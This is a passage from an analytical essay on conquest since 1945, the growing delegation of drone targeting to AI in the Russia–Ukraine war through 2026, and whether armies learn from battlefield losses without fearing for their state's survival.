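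These times are far too long for elimination to explain how military practices spread. Conscription, railways and general staffs all spread across dozens of countries within a century. Given how rarely states were destroyed in that period, most of the countries that ended up with them must have adopted them as existing states, rather than being replaced by states that already had them.

### Why conquest became rare after 1945

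The United Nations Charter, nuclear weapons and a wave of new nation states all fit the timing as explanations. They arrived within a few decades of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Fazal puts most weight on a norm against conquest, a shared standard that one state may not take another's territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted the idea after the First World War. After the Second, the United States helped write it into the UN Charter, and newly independent countries adopted it in their regional organisations. *State Death* argues that American support for the norm has largely prevented states from being taken over by force since 1945. The norm also allowed some lagging states to survive without a capable army. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he had little need to defend his borders.

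Altman (2020) disputes this in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*. Using a fuller list of attempted conquests, Altman finds that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small, ungarrisoned place with few inhabitants and hoped that nobody would fight over it. Small seizures should also have declined if governments were obeying a rule against taking territory, so Altman concludes that governments are mainly trying to avoid war.

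That explains why governments start fewer large invasions, but not why some of them won one and then didn't annex the country. The Soviet Union defeated Hungary in 1956, Vietnam overran Cambodia and the United States occupied Iraq. None of the three annexed the country it had invaded, even though it had already borne the losses and expense of the invasion. Either the norm held them back or they did not want to rule the country.

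The second possibility has some support. Nationalism gives a defeated population a reason to keep resisting, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a dead state returns. She adds that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims. Trade has also reduced the gains from conquest, since buying a neighbour's oil or grain is usually cheaper than seizing it.

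Nuclear weapons probably discouraged great powers from fighting one another and from invading one another's close allies. They do less to explain why so many countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally have survived next to stronger neighbours. Most plausibly, the danger of a large war reduced the number of invasions, while the norm against conquest and the difficulty of occupation kept most successful invaders from annexing the territory they took. The relative importance of these causes matters because a norm that depends on American support could weaken much faster than popular resistance to foreign rule.

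### Whether conquest is returning

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was the first attempt to take control of an entire recognised state since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 2022 Fazal thought other governments could still preserve the norm against conquest by punishing Russia, but by 2025 she was more pessimistic. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, calls the norm a pillar of international order that is now crumbling, although she treats the attempt on the whole of Ukraine as an outlier. She worries that if Russia keeps part of the country, and especially if other governments recognise the transfer, more states will be tempted to try the same thing.

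Pressure on the norm has come from the United States as well as Russia. Goettlich notes that the American president has threatened to take over Canada, Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal. But Goettlich doubts that a world without the present norm would have no limits, since even the colonial powers of the nineteenth century observed some. Governments might instead change their minds about which territories the prohibition protects, a distinction that was decisive for the polities left outside it in the nineteenth century.

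*Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) reports that the number of international conflicts doubled from four in 2024 to eight in 2025. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett 2026) describes this as the most since the Second World War. More wars create more opportunities for conquest, but state deaths have not risen comparably so far. Ukraine was still independent in September 2026, after four and a half years of full-scale war. That month, Peter Dickinson of the Atlantic Council wrote about American-led efforts to end the war by offering Russia limited territorial concessions. Under such a settlement, Ukraine would lose land but continue to exist as a state.

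If states died at the rate they did from 1816 to 1945, today's world of about 195 states would lose roughly one every year. To match that rate, one of the eight conflicts of 2025 would have had to end in a country's destruction, and another war would have to do the same the next year. Fazal expects that if the norm against conquest fails, states that border great powers will be in the most danger. A well-armed country next to Russia or China could then be at greater risk than a lagging state in the middle of the Pacific.

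## Drones and AI in the Russia–Ukraine war, 2022 to 2026

Russia tried to take over Ukraine in 2022 and failed, and the long war that followed gave both armies time to learn. By December 2026 the full-scale war had lasted four years and nine months, about half a year longer than the First World War. It is the first long war in which both sides could have handed targeting decisions to AI, so it is the first real test of whether fighting leads armies to do so.

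People writing about the war use the word "autonomous" loosely. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews, reports that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and that Ukrainians often apply the term to any unmanned machine. An "autonomous" drone may fly itself home, follow a tank that a pilot has picked, or pick the tank itself. Judging how much an army has delegated therefore requires knowing who or what chose the target.

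### Remote control and jamming

At first, people made all the decisions about targets. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute IFRI, begins in spring 2022, when Ukrainian soldiers used small commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Early in 2023, soldiers began to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry explosives and send live video to a pilot, who steers them into the target.

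AI already had a role as an adviser, the lowest degree of delegation. In 2022 Ukrainian volunteers trained software to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. The team, which later became part of the defence ministry, turned to drone video when the front settled and vehicles stopped moving freely. The software came to influence which footage analysts watched first.

Remote control depends on a radio link, and each army tried to jam the other's. Russia began with large jammers on trucks. Ukrainian crews responded with amplifiers and remote antennas, and during 2023 jammers shrank to between 1 and 30 kilograms. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around something valuable. A pilot could fly a drone for several kilometres and lose control of it seconds before it struck. Hills and buildings also cut the link, and Ukraine's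 own jammers often disrupted Ukrainian drones.

### Two answers to jamming

Russia was the first to use software to steer a drone through the last part of its flight, in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Its Lancet-3 attack drone could store an image of a target that an operator had picked, and keep flying towards the target if it moved or the link to the operator failed. This is terminal guidance, which falls under the middle degree of delegation. It sometimes failed, as in footage from January 2024 that shows a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, said that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with similar software in March.

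Ukraine also created its Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024, the new branch that Zhuiko cites against Rosen. Nearly all of Ukraine's drones still had a pilot at the time. Ukraine therefore reorganised its armed forces around drones before it delegated much to them, and another country could do the same without delegating at all. The use of AI later spread beyond the new branch. The 1st Azov Corps, one of the heaviest users of AI in 2026, belongs to the National Guard.

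Fibre-optic drones were the other answer to jamming, and they needed no AI. Each drone trails a thin cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. Ukraine experimented with these drones in 2022 but struggled to make many. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russia took up the idea and increased production from November 2024. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, and Russian models typically reach 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports give 50 or more. Even so, both armies turned to fibre in 2024 and early 2025, when guidance software was proving unreliable. By June 2025 the Ukrainian government was racing to match Russian output.

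For a time, the armies' preferred solution to jamming left people in full control. Military pressure forced both armies to change, but not to delegate to AI. The German army had similarly responded to British tanks by learning to stop them instead of building many of its own.

### What guidance does for hit rates

When terminal guidance worked, drone missions succeeded much more often. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50%. With guidance, the rate rises to about 70 to 80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but by these figures the gain is roughly fivefold for an ordinary pilot and less than twofold for a very good one. Guidance is therefore most useful to an army that lacks good pilots. Soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less, whereas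 learning to fly by hand takes many hours of practice.

Guidance also reduces the number of drones needed to hit a target. If a pilot hits 15% of the time and each attempt is independent, it takes nine drones to get a 75% chance of at least one hit. A single guided drone has the same chance. This fits CSIS's report that guidance can cut the number of drones per target from eight or nine to one or two.

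These figures are estimates from interviews with soldiers and companies, some of which sell guidance software. They do not come from a trial that sent guided and unguided drones against the same targets. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* gives 30 to 50% without AI and a possible 80% with it, so the estimates differ less for guided drones than for unguided ones. A guided drone may also hit a tank but miss the part where a strike would destroy it.

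The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the software for almost two years and still called it "raw" in May 2025. He said the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Two months earlier, CSIS had put the average range for recognising targets in combat at a kilometre. The range probably varied a great deal with the camera, the weather and the kind of target.

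### The judgement of June 2025

Few Ukrainian drones had such software at first. In 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, while the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature.

Yet the same report describes what may have been the war's first drones with the highest degree of delegation. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a new Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six and had a range of up to 80 kilometres. It reportedly found, classified and selected its own targets, and needed no operator to approve the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups. Later that month Fedorov announced a Ukrainian carrier drone that could find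 targets up to 300 kilometres away and attack them with two smaller drones. Both systems were still being tested, and it was unclear how much they could do on their own.

Ukraine was also using AI as a fallback. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* covers an attack in which, by Ukraine's account, software found and struck the targets when drones lost their signal. A person directs such a drone until the link breaks, and then the software takes over. An army can truthfully describe this as human control with an emergency backup, but how often the software takes over depends on enemy jamming. Where jamming is heavy, that could be most of the time.

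### How AI drones spread in 2026

By early 2026 terminal guidance had become a normal part of short-range drone warfare. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation in January, reported that drones on both sides sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack by themselves. Kostiuk and colleagues write in their February study that the pilot usually hands over control for the last few hundred metres, while people keep the decision to kill. Some Ukrainian units flew three to eight drones together, with software coordinating their routes and timing. These groups were far smaller than the hundreds of drones that military theorists usually mean by a swarm.

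The bigger change in 2026 came well behind the front. Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks when Euromaidan Press published *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. In May 2026, Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* reported that the Azov Corps was hunting supply trucks up to 100 miles from the front with American-supplied Hornet drones. The corps was launching so many that they occasionally crossed paths. By July the same newsletter had run the headline *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*.

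It is less clear whether the Hornet's operators or its software choose which trucks to attack. Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026) says that the Hornet needs very little help from its operators, but that the drones seem to communicate over a radio network boosted by Starlink satellites, so someone may still be able to approve or cancel an attack. *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a different Ukrainian system, the TFL-1, in which a person chooses the target and the software continues the attack if the link fails.

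Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack military trucks along a certain road. The officer has chosen the road and the kind of target, but if the software picks a particular truck and nobody confirms the choice, the software has chosen whom to attack. That is the highest degree of delegation, even if the officer would say that people are still in charge. The larger the search area, the more of the decision is left to the software.

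In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, published Martyshchenko's *Found – hit. Already without an operator*. It quotes a user who says the AI can see a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square before the person notices it. If the pilot still has to approve the attack, the software has found the target but not chosen it. The headline suggests that some drones now both find and choose targets.

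Russia has reached a similar point, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russian forces attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The Kyiv attack does not by itself show that the drones chose their own targets, because autonomous guidance can mean only flying to a preset location without satellite navigation.

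| Period | Main development | Degree of delegation | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2023 | Piloted drones, with software sorting some footage | Lowest | A person |
| Mid-2023 to 2024 | First guided drones, Russian and then Ukrainian | Middle, on few drones | A person |
| May 2025 | Trials of Russian drone groups and a Ukrainian carrier drone | Highest, reportedly | Software, reportedly |
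| Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Guidance spreads on short-range drones | Middle | Usually a person |
| May to July 2026 | Longer-range Ukrainian drones hunt trucks | Middle or highest | Unclear |
| October to December 2026 | Reports that both sides have drones that strike without an operator | Highest, on an unknown number | Software, in some cases |

The Institute for the Study of War's judgement was reasonable in June 2025 but out of date within about a year. The institute had also expected the armies to begin by using AI for particular tasks, such as attacking armoured vehicles or aircraft. They did, though hunting supply trucks became the most prominent task. Full delegation may still be rare. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Ukraine produced 4 million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025 and would produce 5 to 6 million in 2026. Those totals include ordinary piloted drones and do not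 show how many machines choose their own targets.

### How fast each side copied the other

Either army can copy the other's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS. Software takes longer to copy, partly because Ukrainian companies encrypt it. Russia's Lancet-3 gives a rough idea of the delay, since Ukraine demonstrated its own guided drones three to nine months after Russia first used them. Mass production is much harder than a demonstration, and Ukraine needed another two years to make AI drones common.

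Ukraine was the first to try fibre-optic drones, but Russia mass-produced them, and Ukraine had to catch up two years after its own experiments. Russia has generally been better at producing proven designs in quantity, while Ukraine has been quicker to try new ones. CEPA's *What Makes Ukrainian Defense Technology So Effective* reports that Ukraine's design cycles take weeks.

The Russian government has been taking control of the volunteer groups that produced many of the country's drone innovations, and has restricted their fundraising and visits to the front. The Institute for the Study of War thinks this could slow Russia's development of AI. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* finds that Ukraine, by contrast, had no long-term strategy for military AI and concentrated on immediate tactical needs. Its developers were also short of money, computing power and AI specialists.

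Russia used machine vision in combat before Ukraine did, and may also have been the first to test drones that chose their own targets. It did this although its survival as a state was not in question. Ukrainian commentators have nonetheless sometimes dismissed Russia's AI efforts. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, for example, argues that Russia lacks strong engineering talent in AI and mocks its plans to power its AI computers.

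Neither side has kept an advantage for long. In August 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) found that new Russian drones and tactics were helping Russia advance on important towns. That December, Kirichenko's *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (2025) described a Russian lead. About six months later, Horowitz and colleagues argued that Ukraine had reversed Russia's momentum and, among other gains, had taken 78 square miles in five days in February 2026.

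This supports Tattar's view that enemies imitate or counter an innovation before it can decide a war. It also fits wartime learning much better than elimination, because both states survived and both now delegate more to AI than they did in 2022. It is hard to tell from how the armies fared how much AI in particular helped, because Ukraine was also making more drones, extending their range and using fibre-optic cables and nets.

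### Why delegation came when it did

Jamming explains why both armies wanted AI guidance. They began using machine vision as small jammers were spreading, and they used it for the part of the flight where jamming was worst. Jamming explains the timing of wider adoption less well, because it was already severe in 2023 but AI drones became common only in 2026. Over short distances, the armies could avoid jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables. Those cables cannot reach a truck 100 miles behind the front, so the growth of longer-range attacks in 2026 probably created a need for AI.

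Ukraine also had too few soldiers. Replacing people in direct combat was the central aim of its technology policy, and CSIS calls this an "existential necessity" given Russia's larger forces. But removing soldiers from danger does not require delegating their decisions to machines. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines by remote control. Terminal guidance saves training time but still requires a pilot to find the target. Automation greatly reduces the number of people needed only when one operator can run several drones or the drones need no operator.

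Russia fielded guided drones first despite having more soldiers, so a shortage of soldiers cannot have been essential to fielding them. Such a shortage may still explain why Ukraine wants to go further.

Much of the delay was spent waiting for the technology to get better and cheaper. Ukrainian firms adapted free, publicly available software and trained small models that ran on inexpensive chips. One company told CSIS that its guidance unit cost only $50 to $100. But in the summer of 2024, the head of another Ukrainian drone company was still blaming weak guidance software for slow progress. If the software became good enough only in 2025 or 2026, that would explain why armies that wanted it in 2023 had to wait.

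Russia obtained the necessary electronics despite sanctions. The Russian group drone of May 2025 reportedly relied heavily on foreign parts. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in the Geran-5, a newer long-range drone.

Ukraine in particular had help from foreign companies. The American data company Palantir gave it software for free, and the Hornet was important to the campaign against trucks. Some of these firms also had to learn from the war. Skydio, an American drone maker, had developed its tracking software to film athletes. Its older drones failed under Russian jamming, and its staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a better one. But Russia made similar progress without these companies' help, so they probably affected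 how fast Ukraine progressed more than whether it did.

Comparing the two armies therefore suggests that jamming and cheap technology, which they had in common, led them to adopt guidance. But Ukraine may have adopted it partly because Russia had it, which weakens the comparison. The United States, which was not fighting such a war, had the same chips and far more money, but by mid-2026 its programme for buying cheap drones in quantity had ordered only 22,320 and received fewer than 3,000, according to Horowitz and colleagues. The United States may not need millions of small drones, since it has a powerful air force, but the contrast still suggests that available technology spreads much faster when an army is losing drones to jammers every day.

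Armies at war can prepare for the next stage of fighting as well as respond to the last one, but they can test their forecasts within weeks. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander of Ukraine's armed forces, has warned that autonomous weapons will make the battlefield "totally ruthless" by 2027, Euromaidan Press reports. Russia recently attacked by day with jet-powered drones, although they work better at night, and analysts cited by Kryzhanivska think it was calibrating autonomous systems for later attacks.

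### What people still decided

According to the CSIS study of March 2025 and the IFRI study of February 2026, people still decided whether to use lethal force. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, gave one reason when he said that AI, though used almost everywhere, could make mistakes. The Kyiv Independent adds that small drones carry small computers and cannot rely on a distant data centre, because they most need autonomy when they have lost contact. Both armies also use decoys, such as inflatable tanks, and it is hard to predict how AI will respond to something new.

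Those reasons are technical, so they will weaken as the software improves. Legal responsibility is a more lasting obstacle. Kostiuk and colleagues point out that no legal framework holds a machine responsible, so a person must answer for each use of lethal force. Ukraine says it intends to follow international law, but that law is unsettled on autonomous weapons. There is also pressure toward autonomy. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country fighting for survival should balance autonomy and ethics.

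Software that recognises a vehicle may not be able to identify whose it is. One Ukrainian system that CSIS describes can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. A van is probably a military target on a road that only the Russian army uses, but on a road through an occupied town it may belong to a local family. A person with good intelligence is more likely than the software to distinguish the two cases. Delegation is therefore less likely to kill civilians in some places than in others, but an army under pressure may not limit delegation to the safer places.

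People also did most of the planning for long-range attacks. In early 2025, an operator of Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, received a plan of 15 to 20 pages before each mission. Analysts and intelligence officers had chosen the target and studied its air defences. The drone could fly parts of the route alone, but a person usually controlled the final approach. On short-range drones, by contrast, the pilot flies most of the way and the software finishes the attack.

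Ground robots were further behind. Fighting constantly changes the terrain, which makes it hard to train software to cross it. On 2 December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation for a ground robot on a combat mission, and called it the first such mission in the world. Armies had allowed some drones to find their own way years earlier.

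By the end of 2026, some drones were probably choosing which truck to hit, but commanders still made decisions about the wider battle, such as which roads to attack and how many drones to use. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in October that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, had warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

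## Whether armies learn without the threat of destruction

Russia learned to use guided drones in a war that never threatened its survival as a state. This counts against J. C. Sharman's argument that we can assume states learn well only if rivals often destroy the ones that learn badly. If Sharman is right, elimination and wartime learning are not really competing explanations, because armies would learn reliably only where rivals destroyed the states that failed to learn.

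### What Sharman's argument leaves out

Sharman's argument has three premises:

1. Learning from war is so hard that nobody should take it for granted that states do it well.
2. A high death rate among bad learners would make up for this, because mostly good learners would remain.
3. Few states die.

The record of state deaths supports the third premise, at least since 1945. The first premise is weaker for a long war than for the decades between wars. The second may overstate how well elimination removes bad learners, because Fazal's findings suggest that the states that died were not even reliably the weak ones.

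These premises show that learning well requires evidence, but not that states learn badly. That conclusion would require a fourth premise, that only a state's destruction can make it learn.

Economists have tested a similar premise on firms. Plants in more competitive markets tend to be more productive. Competition may raise the average by closing the worst plants, or it may push the surviving plants to improve. Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, tried to separate these effects in the ready-mix concrete industry. He tested whether stronger competition shifted more business to better plants, corrected the averages for plants that had closed, and checked whether competition changed the spread of productivity as closures would. None of these tests showed stronger selection of better plants in competitive markets. Competition seemed to raise productivity directly,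 perhaps through specialisation or better management.

So even among firms, where the argument about selection began, competition can improve the survivors without forcing more of the others to close. Evidence from one industry cannot settle the question for all firms, let alone for armies, and a concrete plant gets far more regular feedback than a general staff. The owners of the surviving plants may also have feared bankruptcy, so Backus does not show that plants would improve without that fear. A state might likewise learn because it fears being destroyed, even though states rarely are, or because losing battles is bad enough.

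### Selection inside an army

Even if the state survives, a lost battle can destroy soldiers, units and the reputation of a tactic. Johnson (2009), in *Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare*, argues that these losses are enough for selection to work inside an army, provided that soldiers vary (in training or marksmanship, for example), the worse ones are more likely to be killed or captured, and new recruits learn from the survivors. The army then gets better during the war even if no general works out why.

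Without the last condition, the army would shrink, and a stronger enemy could win by killing faster than the army improved. Copying also makes the process much faster than natural selection, because one soldier can teach a new trick to many others within hours. Darwinian selection and Lamarckian learning therefore work together inside an army, and the result for the state is wartime learning.

Johnson uses the theory to predict that the weaker side in a war will adapt faster. It usually loses more people, so selection acts on it more strongly. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the insurgents also came from varied backgrounds and followed no common manual, which gave them more methods to select from. They stayed in the area for years, while American soldiers left after short tours. Johnson borrows a comparison from biology, in which a rabbit has more at stake than the fox chasing it because the rabbit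 could lose its life and the fox only a meal.

Johnson's evidence for the prediction is thin. Between 1966 and 1968, the number of enemy soldiers killed for each American killed in Vietnam showed no clear trend, although the United States sent many more troops and machines. A similar ratio for Iraq from 2003 to 2006, which also counts captured insurgents, showed no sign of American improvement. But the ratio would stay flat if both sides improved at the same speed or if neither improved. If the weaker side had been adapting faster, it should have fallen. Johnson suggests that the American effort in Iraq did become less effective after accounting for the extra troops, but he leaves proper measurement to later work.

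An American Air Force officer who worked on Afghanistan told Johnson he estimated that the enemy took only 14 days to adapt to a new American tactic. He also noticed that American units got better at reducing casualties from roadside bombs the longer they stayed. So American soldiers did learn from being attacked, but they took much of their local knowledge with them when they went home. French conscripts in Algeria stayed for 28 months after training and came to understand the rebels' tactics, although France still lost that war.

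Selection of this kind fails if the killing is random. Johnson gives indiscriminate bombardment as an example, and artillery did much of the killing on the Western Front. Many survivors there were probably lucky rather than skilful, so the armies had to learn mainly by studying what had happened.

Weapons may fit the theory better than soldiers do. An army that loses many drones can compare the designs and order more of the ones that get through, so it can improve its guidance software through losses that kill none of its own people.

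The Russia–Ukraine war does not clearly support the prediction about the weaker side. Ukraine had the smaller forces and was generally quicker to try new designs, but Russia fielded guided drones first. The war does not clearly contradict the theory either, because Johnson expects selection to act about equally on two large conventional armies, such as the German and Soviet armies in the Second World War.

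### Generals who lose their jobs

Armies rarely lose generals in battle, so selection acts on generals only if someone dismisses those who fail. In the Second World War, the US Army relieved 16 of its 155 division commanders for cause, according to Defense Media Network's review of Thomas Ricks's *The Generals*. In Vietnam, military superiors removed only one general for incompetence, according to an article from CNAS (2012), a Washington research group. A second CNAS (2012) article reports that hundreds of Army generals served in the wars after 2001, and that the military apparently relieved none of them for being ineffective in combat. Civilian leaders did dismiss some senior commanders.

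Ricks thinks the lack of dismissals helps explain the American failures in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Claremont Review of Books accuses him of basing whole sections of the book on heavily biased sources. The figures also don't show how many of the generals who kept their jobs should have been dismissed.

However, the United States was in little danger of conquest in any of these wars, including the Second World War, so fear for the state's existence cannot easily explain why its army dismissed failing commanders in that war but kept them in the others. Ricks's explanation is that relieving generals became harder in small, messy and unpopular wars, beginning with Korea.

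Harsher punishment would not necessarily produce better learning. A general who expects disgrace after a defeat may choose the plan that is easiest to defend afterwards, even if it doesn't suit the battlefield. Armies also try to learn from failures that carry much smaller penalties. Engelsberg Ideas' *The misfortunes of war* notes that American and Australian training centres use failure to teach units. An exercise can teach a unit a great deal, but only about the kind of enemy the organisers thought to include.

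### States that lost wars and survived

A state can lose territory and its government in a war and still remain independent. Nineteenth-century Latin America is a good place to study what happens afterwards, because its wars could be very severe but the losing states almost always survived. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 caused about 310,000 battle deaths, more than the Crimean War, yet Paraguay remained a state after losing to Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay.

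In *Bringing War Back in* (2021), the political scientist Luis Schenoni argues that defeat left such states weaker for decades, and that physical destruction was only part of the reason. War let central governments tax more and build up the army over the objections of landowners, warlords and the church in the provinces. Victory made these policies popular, while defeat discredited them and brought to power their opponents, who kept the central state weak to protect their own autonomy.

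Before the war, the Paraguayan state owned about 90% of the land, and its foundry made cannon, railway tracks and a locomotive. Its army reached 70,000 men during the war but had 2,500 afterwards. After the occupying armies began to leave in 1876, the president, a former president and a leading presidential candidate were murdered. In the 1880s the government sold much of the public land.

Governments elsewhere in the region were also in danger. On the blog Broadstreet, Schenoni reports that coups and civil wars were twice as likely during international wars. A ruler could therefore have a strong personal reason to avoid defeat even if nobody was likely to conquer the country.

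To estimate the effect of defeat, Schenoni followed railway mileage and government revenue per person in 18 countries from 1865 to 1913. He used a method known as difference-in-differences, which compares how the losers changed after their defeats with how other countries changed over the same years. After allowing for influences such as exports and the size of the army, he found that losers had 391 fewer miles of railway than expected and about 17% less revenue per person. Without those allowances, the figures are 1,719 miles and about 41%. (Schenoni gives the last figure as 70%, but his coefficient is on a logarithmic scale and implies the smaller fall.)

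Gachet and Baquero-Mendez (2026), in *Victory, Institutions, and State Formation in Latin America*, found that Schenoni's estimates looked too precise because he had not properly allowed for the similarity between observations of the same country in different years. After they corrected this, the effect of defeat on railways was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on revenue was borderline, with one test giving a 12% chance of an estimate at least that large if defeat made no difference. The estimated drop in revenue was larger and more precise in a set of 14 countries, and it was largest where colonial economies had relied heavily on exploiting imported labour. Only six countries in Schenoni's list of wars lost, so the evidence that defeat reduced revenue is only suggestive.

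Railways and revenue are also poor measures of how well an army learns. Still, if Schenoni is right about the politics, a defeated country can learn the opposite of what its army needs. The losers concluded that their officers and officials had failed them, and they cut back the institutions that would have had to carry out any reform. A country that lost to an enemy with autonomous weapons might similarly decide that its generals did not deserve more money.

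The timing of military reform after the War of the Pacific fits this account. Chile, which won, brought in foreign instructors ten years before Peru, which lost.

Some defeated states did rebuild. *Overview*, the opening chapter of Schenoni's 2024 book, mentions Prussia after 1806 and Germany and Japan after 1945, and attributes their recovery to new outside threats that made a strong state necessary again. This brings Schenoni close to Sharman, since it implies that a state needs fear to keep learning after a defeat. But the claim is hard to test, because one can find some threat to almost any country that recovers. Peru also had a threatening neighbour but was slow to reform.

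Schenoni does not support the elimination argument. *Overview* stresses that weak states frequently win wars, and that Paraguay was the most capable of the four states when its war began. If defeat had destroyed the losing state, the war would have eliminated the best-organised of the four.

### Three armies with different stakes

One can test more directly whether a state must fear for its existence by comparing armies whose states had different amounts to lose.

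| Army | What its state could lose | Main enemy | What the army did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2022–26 | Its independence | A larger conventional army | Created a drone branch and kept trying new designs |
| Russia, 2022–26 | Captured territory and influence, perhaps its government | A smaller conventional army with foreign support | Fielded guided drones first and mass-produced fibre-optic ones |
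| United States in Iraq and Afghanistan | Influence and prestige | Insurgents | Changed its equipment and tactics, but slowly |

Hunzeker told Filipoff that American learning was "not particularly agile" in Iraq or Afghanistan. He agreed with a veteran who said that the army's system for learning lessons only collected them and passed them round. Johnson gives body armour as an example. A Pentagon study found in 2005 that 80% of the Marines who had died of upper-body wounds could have survived with newer armour, which had existed since 2003 but took too long to reach the troops. The Americans did make changes, such as flying helicopters at night and buying vehicles with V-shaped hulls to deflect explosions, but the insurgents kept finding new ways to attack them.

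Russia is the most informative of the three cases. Its army kept changing its methods for more than four years, even though Ukraine could not conquer Russia. This case alone refutes the claim that an army learns only if its state is in danger of destruction.

A defender of that claim could reply that Russia's leaders saw the danger differently. They have told the public that the war is a struggle for national survival, and some leaders may believe it. Vladimir Putin may also fear that defeat would end his rule, as military failure helped to end the tsar's in 1917. But a ruler can lose power without the state losing its independence, and wars bring down governments much more often than they destroy states.

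A better reply is that Russia may have learned quickly because Ukraine did. If fear for its survival made Ukraine inventive, Ukraine's inventions would have forced Russia to respond, so a threat to one state would have driven learning in both. The two armies copied and countered each other so closely that their record cannot rule this out. Ruling it out would require evidence from a long war in which neither state's survival was at stake and both armies still learned quickly.

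The American case is harder to interpret because low stakes came with several other conditions that could slow learning. American losses were small compared with the enemy's, tours were short, and generals rarely lost their jobs over poor performance. The enemy hid among civilians, which made it difficult to tell whether a method was working. The United States could also withdraw, as it did from Afghanistan in 2021 and Britain had from the Southern Cameroons.

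Ukraine's case doesn't show how much fear contributes to learning either, because the threat to the country's existence coincided with heavy jamming, a shortage of soldiers and a supply of cheap commercial technology. Zhuiko's view that the threat overcame bureaucratic delays is plausible, but nobody can test it by comparing the same army in a war with less at stake.

The First World War allows a rough check, because Hunzeker describes its stakes as existential too. He ranks the German army above the French, even though the Germans fought mostly on other countries' soil and the French had German troops on theirs. Philpott and Boff dispute the ranking, but even if they are right, it would be hard to explain the differences between the armies by how much each state had to fear, since Britain, France and Germany all had strong reasons to avoid defeat.

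### What battlefield losses need to teach an army

An army can learn from battlefield losses even when its state does not fear destruction, as Russia's has. Losses seem to be enough when the army keeps its experienced people, a commander with the power to change its methods hears what they know, and the government is determined to go on fighting. Losses alone are not enough. American units in Afghanistan learned from theirs but took much of that knowledge home with them, and some Latin American governments responded to defeat by dismantling the institutions that could have used the lesson.

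A threat to the state's existence makes that determination much more likely. It probably matters most after an army has found a better method, when someone has to pay for it and overrule the people who prefer the old one. Other motives, such as a ruler's fear of losing office or refusal to give up captured land, can have the same effect.

Sharman is still right that nothing guarantees armies will learn the right lessons. A state that can survive its mistakes may keep a bad practice for years or adopt a new one because it looks successful. Even if its state were not under threat, an army could respond to real losses by letting machines choose targets, and wrongly believe that this helps.

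## What each mechanism predicts about when states delegate

An army that hands targeting to machines because of its losses does so during a war, whereas a worried government might do so years earlier. If rivals destroy the states that have not delegated, the share of delegating states rises only once those states are gone. Dates can therefore help to show which mechanism is at work, but one must first determine how much of the rise came from states disappearing and how much from states changing.

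### Splitting the rise in two

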